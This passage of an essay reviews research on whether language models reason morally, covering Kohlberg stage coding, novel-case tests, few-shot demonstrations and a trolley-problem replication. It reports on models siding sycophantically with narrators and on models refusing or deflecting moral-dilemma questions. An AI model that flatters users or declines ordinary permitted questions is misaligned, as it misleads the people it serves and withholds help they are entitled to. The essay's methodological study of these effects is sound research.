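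The recommended actions changed with the dilemma, although the stages barely did. Almost all answers favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise cases, and almost all favoured following it in the doctor's case. The Heinz and lifeboat cases fell in between. This fits the view that one can infer little about the recommended action from a stage code. But it contradicts the researchers' stronger claim that the models gave identical outputs to different problems.

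The mismatches between reasons and actions are also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and each stage includes reasons for either action. Kasat and colleagues expect post-conventional reasoning to go with breaking rules. But a doctor may follow the rule and tell a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to know. That reason is post-conventional and fits the action, yet their scheme would apparently treat the pair as a mismatch.

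The reliability of the coding is largely unknown. The researchers present the three judge models' similar average stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35) as a sign of stability, but judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers. The paper gives no measure of item-by-item agreement, such as kappa, and the researchers leave the comparison with human coders to future work.

They acknowledge a possible circularity. Developers train models to respect rights and avoid harm, and the top of Kohlberg's scale describes much the same kind of answer, so we would expect high scores whether or not the model reasons. As a partial control, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model, which they say used fewer moral words and scored lower than its general-purpose relatives. Their averages don't support the claim that it scored lower. The programming model scored 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, the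 general-purpose relative closest to it in size, scored 5.00.

Some of the published figures also conflict. The percentages in the table above imply an average stage of 5.12, which is lower than the average for any of the three prompts. The table and the prompt averages therefore can't come from the same set of codes. A separate breakdown by model shows Stage 4 answers in only two models, at about 11 per cent each. This would put Stage 4 at less than 2 per cent of all answers instead of 10 per cent.

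The conflict helps to explain a puzzle about the distance between models and people. Kasat and colleagues measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P is the models' distribution, Q is the human one, and H is entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier. The percentages in the table give 2.172 − 1.817, or about 0.36 bits. The paper reports an average of 0.71 across the models.

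The average divergence across models can exceed the divergence of their pooled answers, because pooled answers can be more spread out than each model's own. For example, a model that always answers at Stage 5 has a divergence of 0.68 from the human reference, and one that always answers at Stage 6 has a divergence of 0.85. The average is 0.77, but the divergence of their pooled answers is 0.63.

This effect can't account for the whole difference. Even if every model always kept to one stage, the pooled percentages would limit the average to about 0.70, and most of the models used at least two stages. The conflicting data probably matter more. Reconstructing each model's distribution from the separate breakdown and its average stage gives a mean divergence of about 0.61 bits, which is much closer to 0.71 but still doesn't match. The paper also gives two incompatible ranges for the individual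 models, 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and above 0.60 in another.

On either set of figures, the models gave far more post-conventional reasons than the human reference. It is less clear what this implies about their reasoning. Kasat and colleagues assume that a model that truly reasoned would move towards the typical adult pattern, with most answers at Stage 4. But a good reasoner might appeal to principles more often than the average adult, and a model might learn to apply principles without first going through a period of fearing punishment.

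The study had no few-shot condition, so it can't show how easily examples in the prompt would shift the models away from this language. A few demonstrations with Stage 4 reasons about law and order might have changed the counts a great deal or hardly at all.

Its most useful result for the language view may be that Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, averages 5.17, compared with 5.22 for GPT-4o and 5.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model that small gets nearly the same code as much more capable ones, the code probably doesn't measure much of what makes them more capable.

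### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, called the same difficulty "the facsimile problem" in *Nature* in 2026. A model may produce a copy of moral reasoning that looks just like the real thing on ordinary tests. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, explained the argument in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. He distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations).

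Someone who has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test can do well on it without being able to add, but new sums would expose this. Models may have seen the familiar moral dilemmas in training, so Haas and colleagues propose testing them on new cases in which the obvious association leads to the wrong answer.

*Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would be the child's social father and biological half-brother. The case resembles incest, but no relatives have sex, and the child's genetic parents need not be related to each other. A model that merely associates these family relationships with incest would condemn the donation for a reason that doesn't apply. A better answer might still raise concerns, such as what the child will be told.

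The researchers also propose changing one detail of a case at a time. In a case about a lie to one's spouse, v is the probability that the model calls the lie wrong. A competent model's v should change a lot with a morally relevant detail, such as whether the lie conceals an affair or a surprise party, and hardly at all with an irrelevant one, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that always writes about honesty and trust could get the same code for its reasons in all four versions, so the test depends on changes in v.

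Models would probably pass some of these tests, since they did well when Thomas and colleagues made small edits to short cases. But those cases were simple and similar to those in a well-known public dataset. Harder tests are useful only for a limited time, because a published example such as the sperm donation case can end up in the next model's training data.

Deciding which answers are right is also a problem. UAB Reporter describes the variation in moral norms between cultures as a challenge that no clever test can solve, and says that Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Until such tests exist, the clearest cases are probably those in which nearly everyone agrees whether a detail is relevant, even if they disagree about the verdict. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks that future ones might be.

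### Finding the facts that matter

Most dilemmas already contain the moral vocabulary a coder will look for. The Heinz story, for example, contains little besides a dying woman, an unaffordable drug and a theft. A model that has learned moral language can respond to these cues without working out what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) therefore compared ready-made cases with cases that made what mattered less obvious.

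In each of two experiments, six models answered questions about 12 short cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would be useful. People answered the same questions. Nearly 600 raters per experiment then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. If a model's score is β and the human score is set at 0, the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying relevant features in the first experiment, which corresponds to a probability of about 58 per cent. The table gives these probabilities for that task wherever the model differed significantly from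 people.

| Model | Published cases (%) | New cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45 |

Four models beat people on the published cases, but none did on the new cases, and three did worse than people. We would expect this if models rely partly on moral cues in the text, and the researchers conclude that ordinary tests overestimate moral reasoning. But even on the new cases, the models explained why features mattered and reached a conclusion about as well as people did.

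The cause of the drop is uncertain because several things changed between the experiments. The cases in the first came from published datasets that the models may have seen in training. For the second, the researchers selected unpublished stories and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language. The 2025 preprint by Kilov and colleagues lists deliberately adding irrelevant details as a further step. The published version omits that step from its list of methods, although its abstract and conclusion still refer to irrelevant details. Most raters in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, and most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. A cleaner test would use two versions of each story, one with the moral cues and one without, and the same pool of raters for both.

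The human answers were also not typical. For each case, Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers but used the first answer from each model, which made the comparison harder for the models in both experiments. In the second experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday cases, or the raters may have been unable to recognise it. If so, the raters' preferences may partly reflect style, which the researchers list as a limitation. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

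Tests of this kind are rare. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, and only one may have required models to extract the moral facts from raw information. The researchers compare the usual practice to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then testing it on the remaining 1 per cent. Only three papers examined whether models could detect that they needed more information. Fifty-two compared verdicts with a reference standard, which a model could match by learning what people usually say.

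### People also learn moral language

Defenders of models can reply that people learn moral language from others too. A child hears "that's not fair" from parents and classmates, and can use the phrase long before they can explain what fairness requires. Adults take many of their arguments from religion, politics or the news. So the origin of a phrase doesn't show whether someone reasons with it.

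People's verdicts don't always come from the reasons they state, either. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* starts from the position that human moral judgement is fundamentally intuitive and driven by emotion. It tests models with moral dumbfounding, a method from psychology that uses taboo acts that people strongly condemn even though they harm nobody. Participants in such studies often still insist that the act is wrong after they run out of reasons. If reasons count as mere language whenever the verdict came first, then much human moral talk is mere language too.

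This reply answers arguments from origin, but the codes still don't provide the evidence they seemed to. We rarely judge people by one speech. We also know how they behaved on other occasions, what they gave up for a principle, and whether they apply it when it is inconvenient. Snoswell and colleagues make a similar point about models, arguing that a justification is valuable only if the model would treat the same consideration as equally binding in similar cases.

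Kohlberg's interviewers asked questions that could test whether a model applies the principles it gives, such as whether Heinz should steal the drug for a stranger. Suppose a model's first answer justifies the theft on the ground that any human life comes before property. If its second answer rejects stealing for a stranger without giving a relevant difference, the principle did not constrain that answer. The follow-up question needs to come in a new conversation, because with the first answer in its context, the model may stay consistent simply by continuing the text.

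Kasat and colleagues propose a harder version of the test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive moral language supports the wrong action. They predict that a ventriloquist would choose that action, while a model whose reasons guide its choices would not. The test requires people to agree first on the right action, without relying on the kind of language being tested.

A comparison across models could show whether the codes predict anything beyond wording. For example, 20 models might all permit Heinz's theft, with ten usually appealing to the value of any human life and ten to a husband's duty to his wife. If these reasons affect the models' verdicts, the first ten should be more likely to permit stealing to save a stranger. If both groups permit it equally often, the codes only distinguish how the models talk about the same verdict. Samway and colleagues found something close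 to the second result in their self-driving-car cases.

A positive result would not show whether the reasons produced the verdicts or training shaped both separately, so researchers also run faithfulness experiments that alter the reasons directly. Human participants should answer the same pairs of questions, because some would also save the wife, abandon the stranger and struggle to explain the difference.

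## Do the examples draw out a moral outlook or supply one?

A model that gives mostly consequentialist reasons after four consequentialist demonstrations may already have favored such reasons, or it may be copying the demonstrations. The count of consequentialist reasons is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to change one part of the demonstrations at a time to tell them apart.

### What a demonstration conveys

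In the invented demonstration about the nurse, the reason was "She gave her word, and the patient has a right to decide who knows" and the verdict was "impermissible". Even a demonstration this short gives a model six kinds of information.

| Part of the demonstration | What the model may pick up | How the codes could change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Two short reasons, then one word | Brief answers leave out secondary reasons |
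| Set of labels | The only answers are "permissible" and "impermissible" | Refusals and "it depends" disappear |
| Frequency and order of labels | Most cases, or the latest one, end in "impermissible" | The model repeats that verdict and gives reasons to match |
| Vocabulary | Words such as "right" and "gave her word" | The coder finds more deontological language, whatever the argument |
| Framework of the reasons | Promises and rights settle the question | The model argues from duties in new cases |
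| Verdict on this case | Betraying a confidence is wrong | Answers to similar cases change, and their reasons with them |

Of the six, only the framework comes close to what people mean by a moral outlook. But when someone adds demonstrations to a prompt and the count changes, they have usually changed all six at once.

### Labels, frequency and order

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that was most common among its demonstrations (majority bias) and the label that came last (recency bias). A year later, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. According to *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), this did little harm on several classification tasks, which suggested that models mainly used demonstrations to learn the format and the kind of question. This supports the idea that examples draw out an outlook, since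 a model can't learn correct judgements from random labels.

But random labels still show the model every possible answer. Liu (*In-Context Fixation*, 2026) repeated the experiment and then gave all eight demonstrations the same label. In the main task, a model read a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and named the animal. The six models had between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12 per cent of the dogs, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the demonstrations used both labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still got 42 per cent right when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", but none when all eight were.

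Liu also tried labels drawn from five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". The four models in this test put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog".

Liu read off the answer that each layer of one small Llama model favoured. The middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time, but the last few replaced it with the demonstrated label. So the demonstrations had overridden an ability the model still had. They could override a moral leaning in a similar way, and few-shot answers would then be a worse guide to it than zero-shot ones.

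These are extreme conditions, and eight "cat" labels are fairly good evidence that the task is to answer "cat". The effect shrank to 18 percentage points when Liu used the normal chat format with a Llama model trained to follow instructions. But it is easy to produce one-sided demonstrations by accident. If a researcher draws three cases at random and the two verdicts are equally common, all three will share a verdict a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³). With five cases, all will share a verdict one time in 16.

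A one-sided answer key can also make a moral test meaningless. Thapa, Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Ethical Decision Making in Large Language Models*, gave older models up to 32 demonstrations from the ETHICS dataset. In the questions on utilitarianism, the model had to say whether the first of two scenarios was more pleasant. From their description of the data, it seems the first scenario always was, so the correct answer was always "1". Llama 2, the weakest of the four models on most other topics, scored 97.3 per cent without demonstrations and 99.7 per cent with 32. Many of its written justifications didn't match its answers. A habit of answering "1" would explain the high score, which the researchers call potentially misleading.

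### How newer models use demonstrations

Min and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when Wei and colleagues used deliberately wrong labels in 2023, large models were better at overriding what they had learned in training, while small ones relied more on the usual meanings of words. Demonstrations can therefore supply more to a large model than the early experiments suggested.

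Examples can also change a model's answers selectively. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on ordinary images and on images that contradicted the models' training priors. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of a correct answer on the contradictory images and left it largely unchanged on the ordinary ones. A simple bias towards one label wouldn't produce this pattern. In a test of moral reasoning, the equivalent would be consequentialist demonstrations that change verdicts only where good outcomes require breaking a duty.

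Worked examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one in the question. Including one solution lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and including three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. The losses on difficult science questions were smaller, at 4 to 8 per cent with three solutions. The models tended to treat the new problem as if it were the example and copy the example's steps. One model took the idea of splitting digits into two groups that "sum to around 18" from an example and used it on a divisibility problem where it didn't apply.

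*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) cites a warning that few-shot prompting consistently degrades the performance of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but reports no such drop in a task about interpreting instructions. *ReJump* (2025) found that showing models worked solutions in mathematics affected habits such as checking and backtracking more than how the models broke problems down. If the same holds for moral questions, examples may mainly change the surface features of an answer, which are what a coder reads.

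The best evidence on moral choices comes from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, in which researchers asked models which of two groups to save from death. In the few-shot condition, one prompt contained three examples that favoured one group even though it was smaller, and a matching prompt contained three that favoured the other. The researchers tested models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning.

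Reasoning increased the effect of the examples by 223 per cent, measured in log-odds. If examples raised a group's share from 50 to 62 per cent without reasoning, a change of 0.5 in log-odds, an effect 3.23 times as large would raise it to 83 per cent. On a test of social stereotypes, the increase was 251 per cent. But reasoning made the models less responsive to emotional appeals and to the user's stated preference in the life-and-death choices.

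The chains of thought suggest an explanation. Models often discounted social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason right-handedness might matter. The examples probably supplied this preference, since it is hard to believe that Grok already had a latent one.

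Copying explains only part of the results. When the choice was between rich and poor people, examples favouring either group moved DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 towards saving the rich. Examples also had less effect in everyday dilemmas when they favoured a value, such as honesty, that the options didn't name. To favour honesty, a model has to work out which option is honest, whereas it can follow "save the right-handed" by matching words.

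### Random and targeted demonstrations

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) compares random and targeted demonstrations and shows that examples can affect some measures differently from others. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to write better moral arguments. As a baseline, they gave the original model four demonstrations. The random demonstrations came from the same datasets as the questions. The researchers chose the targeted ones to discourage sycophancy or, for MoralChoice, to show a case under different framings.

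The experiments used the clear and hard scenarios from MoralChoice and ELEPHANT, a collection of 1,391 posts by people seeking advice, each paired with a version told from the opposite side. The sycophancy score measures how often the model sided with the narrator in both versions.

| | No demonstrations | Four random | Four targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with option order, hard cases (%) | 14.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
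| Verdict changes with option order, clear cases (%) | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Model recognises ambiguity, hard cases (%) | 16.0 | 30.3 | 22.1 |
| Clear cases called irresolvable (of 587) | 5 | 103 | 32 |
| Sycophancy (%) | 45.3 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the narrator's framing (%) | 5.2 | 81.4 | 29.0 |

Random demonstrations made verdicts on hard cases much steadier, which suggests that examples of any kind can produce steadiness. The drop from 14.3 to 4.3 per cent is therefore not good evidence that a moral view became more definite, especially as verdicts on clear cases became less steady.

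The same demonstrations led the model to call 103 clear cases (17.5 per cent) irresolvable. If "recognises ambiguity" counts the same kind of answer, the difference between hard and clear cases was about 15 percentage points without demonstrations, 13 with random ones and 17 with targeted ones. The model gave this answer far more often but hardly improved at distinguishing hard cases from clear ones. This is puzzling because the MoralChoice demonstrations all came from clear cases.

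The fall in sycophancy from 45.3 to 26.8 per cent is the most promising result for the idea that examples bring out better judgement. Random demonstrations didn't produce it, so the content of the targeted ones must have mattered. But a model that condemned every narrator would score zero on sycophancy without judging well. If most of the targeted demonstrations ended in verdicts against the narrator, majority bias could account for part of the fall. Counting the posts where the model condemned the narrator in both versions would help settle this.

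The figures for accepting the narrator's framing need more caution because the original model scored the answers itself. It found this fault in 5.2 per cent of the answers written without demonstrations, while a larger model found it in 54.3 per cent, and the two models' agreement on individual answers was close to chance. The larger model didn't rescore the answers written with demonstrations.

### Counting the experimenter's own words

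The wording of demonstrations can mislead a coder, just as it can inflate a word count. Suppose a researcher writes demonstrations full of phrases such as "the outcome" and "the greatest benefit", and a model then answers:

> The best outcome is for Heinz to keep his marriage vow, because he gave his word.

If an argument rests on a promise but uses consequentialist words from the few-shot examples, a coder who goes by vocabulary will call it consequentialist. The measurement becomes circular if the judge's instructions also define consequentialism with those words.

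An instruction can also supply a moral outlook, and more openly than examples do. One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) requires the model to begin its reason with "From a [ethical framework] perspective" and to choose between deontology and utilitarianism. This is a convenient way to get a label from the model, but it makes little sense to count the required openings as evidence that the model thinks in terms of ethical theories.

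The judge must not see the demonstrations either. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a system for marking answers to questions about videos, in which the judge's prompt included marked examples. The labels in those examples biased the judge's own marks. In a moral study, a judge that receives the whole conversation could pick up the consequentialist vocabulary from the demonstrations and read it into the answer.

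Researchers can reduce the circularity by writing the demonstrations in plain language, without the terms in the codebook. For example, a consequentialist reason can be written as "More patients will fall ill." They can also count verdicts in cases where the two frameworks disagree, because a verdict needs no interpretation. If a model has adopted consequentialism, its verdicts should favor breaking a promise more often when doing so would do a little good and nobody would ever find out. If its vocabulary changes but its verdicts don't, the demonstrations probably supplied only the words.

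### A design that separates the effects

Researchers have varied the moral framework in other ways. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) presented trolley problems under ten framings, including a neutral one, but used framing text instead of worked examples. *MoralReason* (2025) provides 680 dilemmas with utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics reasoning, and trains a model on them. No published study seems to have varied the framework of the demonstrations while keeping their verdicts the same, although the MoralReason dilemmas might suit one.

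Such a study could start by giving every demonstration two reasons for the same verdict:

| Case and verdict | Consequentialist reason | Deontological reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse breaks a promise to keep a patient's illness secret: impermissible | Patients who can't trust nurses hide their symptoms, and more of them fall seriously ill. | She gave her word, and the patient has a right to decide who knows. |
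| A driver runs a red light on an empty road to get an injured stranger to hospital: permissible | The stranger may live because of it, and nobody else comes to harm. | Anyone who can rescue a dying person has a duty to try, and that duty outranks a traffic rule. |

The two sets of demonstrations have the same cases, labels and order, and their reasons should be about equally long. Half of the cases are judged permissible and half impermissible, so that the model doesn't learn to associate either framework with permission.

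A further set of examples has the same format but no moral content. Such examples are hard to write. A question about chess ("Is it permissible to move a bishop along a row?") keeps the two labels, but its answer depends on a rule, which might encourage the model to give deontological reasons, so a mixture of topics is safer.

Suppose that the experiment gave these invented results:

| Demonstrations | Consequentialist answers (%) |
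|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Non-moral, same format | 45 |
| Consequentialist | 85 |
| Deontological | 20 |

The rise from 40 to 45 per cent is the effect of having examples in this format. Measured against the non-moral set, consequentialist reasons add 40 points and deontological ones subtract 25. A simple before-and-after comparison of 85 with 40 would overstate the effect of the consequentialist reasons by 5 points, because it would include the effect of the format. The 65-point difference between the two moral sets is the cleanest estimate of the reasons' effect, because everything else in those prompts is the same.

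That difference still reflects both the framework and its vocabulary. One way to separate them is to scramble the words of each reason, as *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) did with worked solutions in mathematics. If scrambled consequentialist reasons still gave 75 per cent, then 30 of the 40 points would not depend on a readable argument. The plain-language demonstrations provide the opposite check by keeping the argument and removing the framework's vocabulary.

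The order of the demonstrations needs a separate control because, with recency bias, the last verdict may influence the model most. Four demonstrations can appear in 24 orders. The researcher can use several of these orders, half ending in "permissible" and half in "impermissible", and repeat the same ones in every condition.

Wang and colleagues had a model write its reasoning with the demonstrations in the prompt, then removed the demonstrations before it answered. This recovered some of the lost accuracy. In a moral experiment, the same step would show whether the demonstrations affected the verdict only through the written reasoning or also directly.

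### Why the set of demonstrations is the unit

One set of four demonstrations might be unusually persuasive or resemble the test cases. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that replacing clean examples with equally valid variants made models worse at classifying film reviews, sometimes worse than with no examples. So the researcher needs several sets with different cases, and error bars that reflect how much the results vary between sets.

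Suppose that five consequentialist sets, with 200 answers each, give shares of 95, 90, 88, 82 and 70 per cent. The average is 85. If the researcher treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

But all 200 answers in a group share whatever is peculiar to their demonstrations. The standard deviation of the five shares is 9.6 points, so the standard error of their average is:

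9.6 / √5 ≈ 4.3 points

With only five sets, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 73 to 97 per cent, instead of 83 to 87. Collecting more answers from the same five sets would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only to about 4.1 points. Using 20 sets with 50 answers each would roughly halve the current standard error with the same total number of answers.

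Each set exists in a consequentialist and a deontological version, so the researcher can subtract one version's share from the other's within each set and then average the differences. This removes much of the variation that comes from the cases themselves. The test dilemmas are also a sample, so a full analysis would allow for variation between them.

Liu followed this principle by resampling the random seeds that determined the demonstrations, rather than individual answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues resampled the test items and don't state how many sets of demonstrations they used. Their intervals therefore don't show whether a different set of four targeted examples would have reduced sycophancy as much.

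### What the results would mean

Even a 65-point difference would fit either answer. The model might have a consequentialist side that it shows only when given examples, or it might have no outlook of its own and follow whatever it reads.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain why the size of the difference alone can't settle the question. They distinguish a model's default, the view it expresses when nobody specifies one, from its steerability, the ability to express another view on request. A model can have a strong default and still be fully steerable. When they trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, the default shifted almost completely early in training, while the ability to argue the other side declined more gradually. They steered the models with instructions, but the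 distinction applies equally to demonstrations. In the invented results, the 40 or 45 per cent is closer to a default, and the 65-point difference measures steerability.

A small difference may also mean that the model can't tell which answers express the requested view. This was the usual problem when steering failed in these experiments, and few of the failures were refusals. So if deontological demonstrations have no effect, the researcher should check that the model can tell deontological reasons from consequentialist ones before concluding that it is committed to consequentialism.

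A possibility between these two answers is that the examples select one of two ways of arguing that the model learned in training. That choice takes only one bit of information, which a few demonstrations can easily supply. This seems the most plausible explanation for a large shift in both directions. If it is right, the 85 per cent figure describes the prompt at least as much as the model.

Differences between models would be better evidence of an outlook. Suppose a second model also gives 45 per cent consequentialist answers after the non-moral demonstrations, but only 60 per cent after the consequentialist sets and 5 per cent after the deontological ones. Both models saw the same text, so the difference must come from the models. The claim that examples draw out an outlook would have more support if the change carried over to verdicts in unfamiliar cases, or if a model returned to the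 same profile of answers after different sets of mixed demonstrations.

The view that the examples supply a moral outlook would gain support if all the models ended up with nearly the same share after the same demonstrations, whatever their starting points. The most informative test would use a principle that nobody holds, such as that an act is right if it takes fewer steps. If models adopted it as readily as consequentialism, their adoption of consequentialism would be little evidence of the outlook they had before. The right-handedness examples come close to this test, and in them the demonstrations supplied the preference.

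## Do the answers survive changes of wording, order and date?

Parts of a prompt other than the demonstrations can also change a moral answer. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and worded the question in several ways. ChatGPT generated arguments for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others.

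Calling a model utilitarian is a claim about its answers to more than one prompt. Haas and colleagues propose tests in which the model's verdict should stay the same under a morally irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of "yes" and "no", and respond to a relevant one. For example, if the runaway trolley threatens one person instead of five, diverting it towards someone else saves no lives on balance, and a model that still recommends it isn't basing its answer on the number of lives saved. Stability is therefore not enough, as the near-uniform Kohlberg stages across dilemmas already suggested. The difficulty is that people disagree about which changes matter morally.

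### The "utilitarian turn" and its replication

Some psychologists think that people who deliberate calmly make more utilitarian judgements. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked whether the same is true of language models. They compared GPT-4o, which answers directly, with o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons first. In one prompt, they named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. In a second prompt, they asked about the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge in front of it.

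Pfeffer and colleagues sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times. On the trolley problem, o1-mini answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 41.5 per cent. On the footbridge problem, o1-mini answered yes 40.1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o never did. The researchers saw "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances" and wondered whether more logical models are more likely to use utilitarian reasoning. They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts.

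Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, did vary them. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the replication used GPT-4o in the same version, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. After repeating the original experiment, Himmelreich sent 100 requests for each of four prompts:

- the original;
- a reversed version, with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No";
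- a described version, which told the story instead of naming it;
- a "neutral" version, which asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

The table gives the percentage of yes answers, with the percentage of non-answers in brackets where there were any. "Yes" always means sacrificing one person to save five.

| | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trolley** | | | | |
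| GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

On the trolley problem, the original prompt again made GPT-4o look much less utilitarian than the reasoning models. But with the described and neutral prompts, all four models answered yes at least 94 per cent of the time. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the trolley answers more robust to wording but not more utilitarian.

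Himmelreich also offers GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample, since it said yes to the original prompt almost every time without reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because the model may simply have been agreeing with the question. In an extra test where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still said yes 91 per cent of the time. Both reasoning models handled the reversal correctly and never said yes.

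Part of the original finding holds in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the story, 71 per cent of o3-mini's answers and 43 per cent of o3's were yes, while the other two models gave none. With the original and reversed prompts, both reasoning models mostly refused or answered no. With the neutral prompt, 88 per cent of o3's answers were no, while o3-mini's were almost evenly divided. The highest figure, 92 per cent, came from GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first. Himmelreich has no good explanation for it.

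### How non-answers change the result

Pfeffer and colleagues sorted non-answers into "Other", for replies that discuss the dilemma without choosing, and "N/A", for outright refusals. They attributed the refusals mostly to OpenAI's restrictions on violent content and left them out of their chart. The chart shows yes answers rising by close to 60 percentage points between the two models, but for the footbridge dilemma the rise is 40 points when refusals are included.

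The yes share can mean the proportion of yes answers among all answers, among all answers except refusals, or among only the clear yes and no answers. The table shows all three for the runs of 1,000 requests with the original prompt.

| Yes share (%) | All answers | Without refusals | Clear answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trolley** | | | |
| GPT-4o, Pfeffer and colleagues | 41.5 | 42.2 | 57.5 |
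| GPT-4o, Himmelreich | 30.3 | 35.1 | 59.4 |
| **Footbridge** | | | |
| o1-mini, Pfeffer and colleagues | 40.1 | 59.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Himmelreich | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| o3-mini, Himmelreich | 3.4 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| o3, Himmelreich | 10.2 | 21.4 | 21.6 |

On the footbridge problem, o3-mini looks less utilitarian than GPT-4o-mini in the first column but nearly four times as utilitarian in the last. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o said yes less often in the replication than in the original study, but this gap disappears when only clear answers are counted. By that count, GPT-4o favoured pulling the lever in both studies, even though fewer than half of all its answers in the replication were yes.

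The middle column also depends on what counts as a refusal. GPT-4o often began with "I'm sorry, but I can't" and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich followed Pfeffer and colleagues in coding these replies as "other", which gave a refusal rate of 13.7 per cent. Counting every reply with such an apology as a refusal raised the rate to 43.6 per cent. If refusals are left out, this stricter rule would also raise the yes share from 35.1 to 53.7 per cent.

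Researchers who leave out non-answers, or who retry until the model gives a valid answer as Samway and colleagues did, assume that the non-answers would have split between yes and no as the clear answers did. The safest alternative is to report the lowest and highest possible yes shares. For o3-mini on the footbridge case, the yes share is 3.4 per cent if every non-answer is counted as a no and 91.9 per cent if every one is counted as a yes. An interval that wide means the prompt measured almost nothing about the model's view of pushing the man.

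Non-answers also differ in kind. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that not giving a simple yes or no may show an appreciation of ethical ambiguity. Himmelreich found that in 28 of the original answers, o1-mini had mistaken the footbridge for a real emergency and recommended mental health services. He thinks refusals are safety behaviour and are no evidence of a model's moral stance. That seems too strong, since a refusal to advise someone to kill could well reflect a moral norm from training. But a refusal can't be coded as deontological without further evidence, and the refusal rate needs to be reported in a separate column.

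Newer models' refusal rates still depend on the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses more often when its instructions contain any moral priming, whether towards rules or consequences.

### The same prompt nine days later

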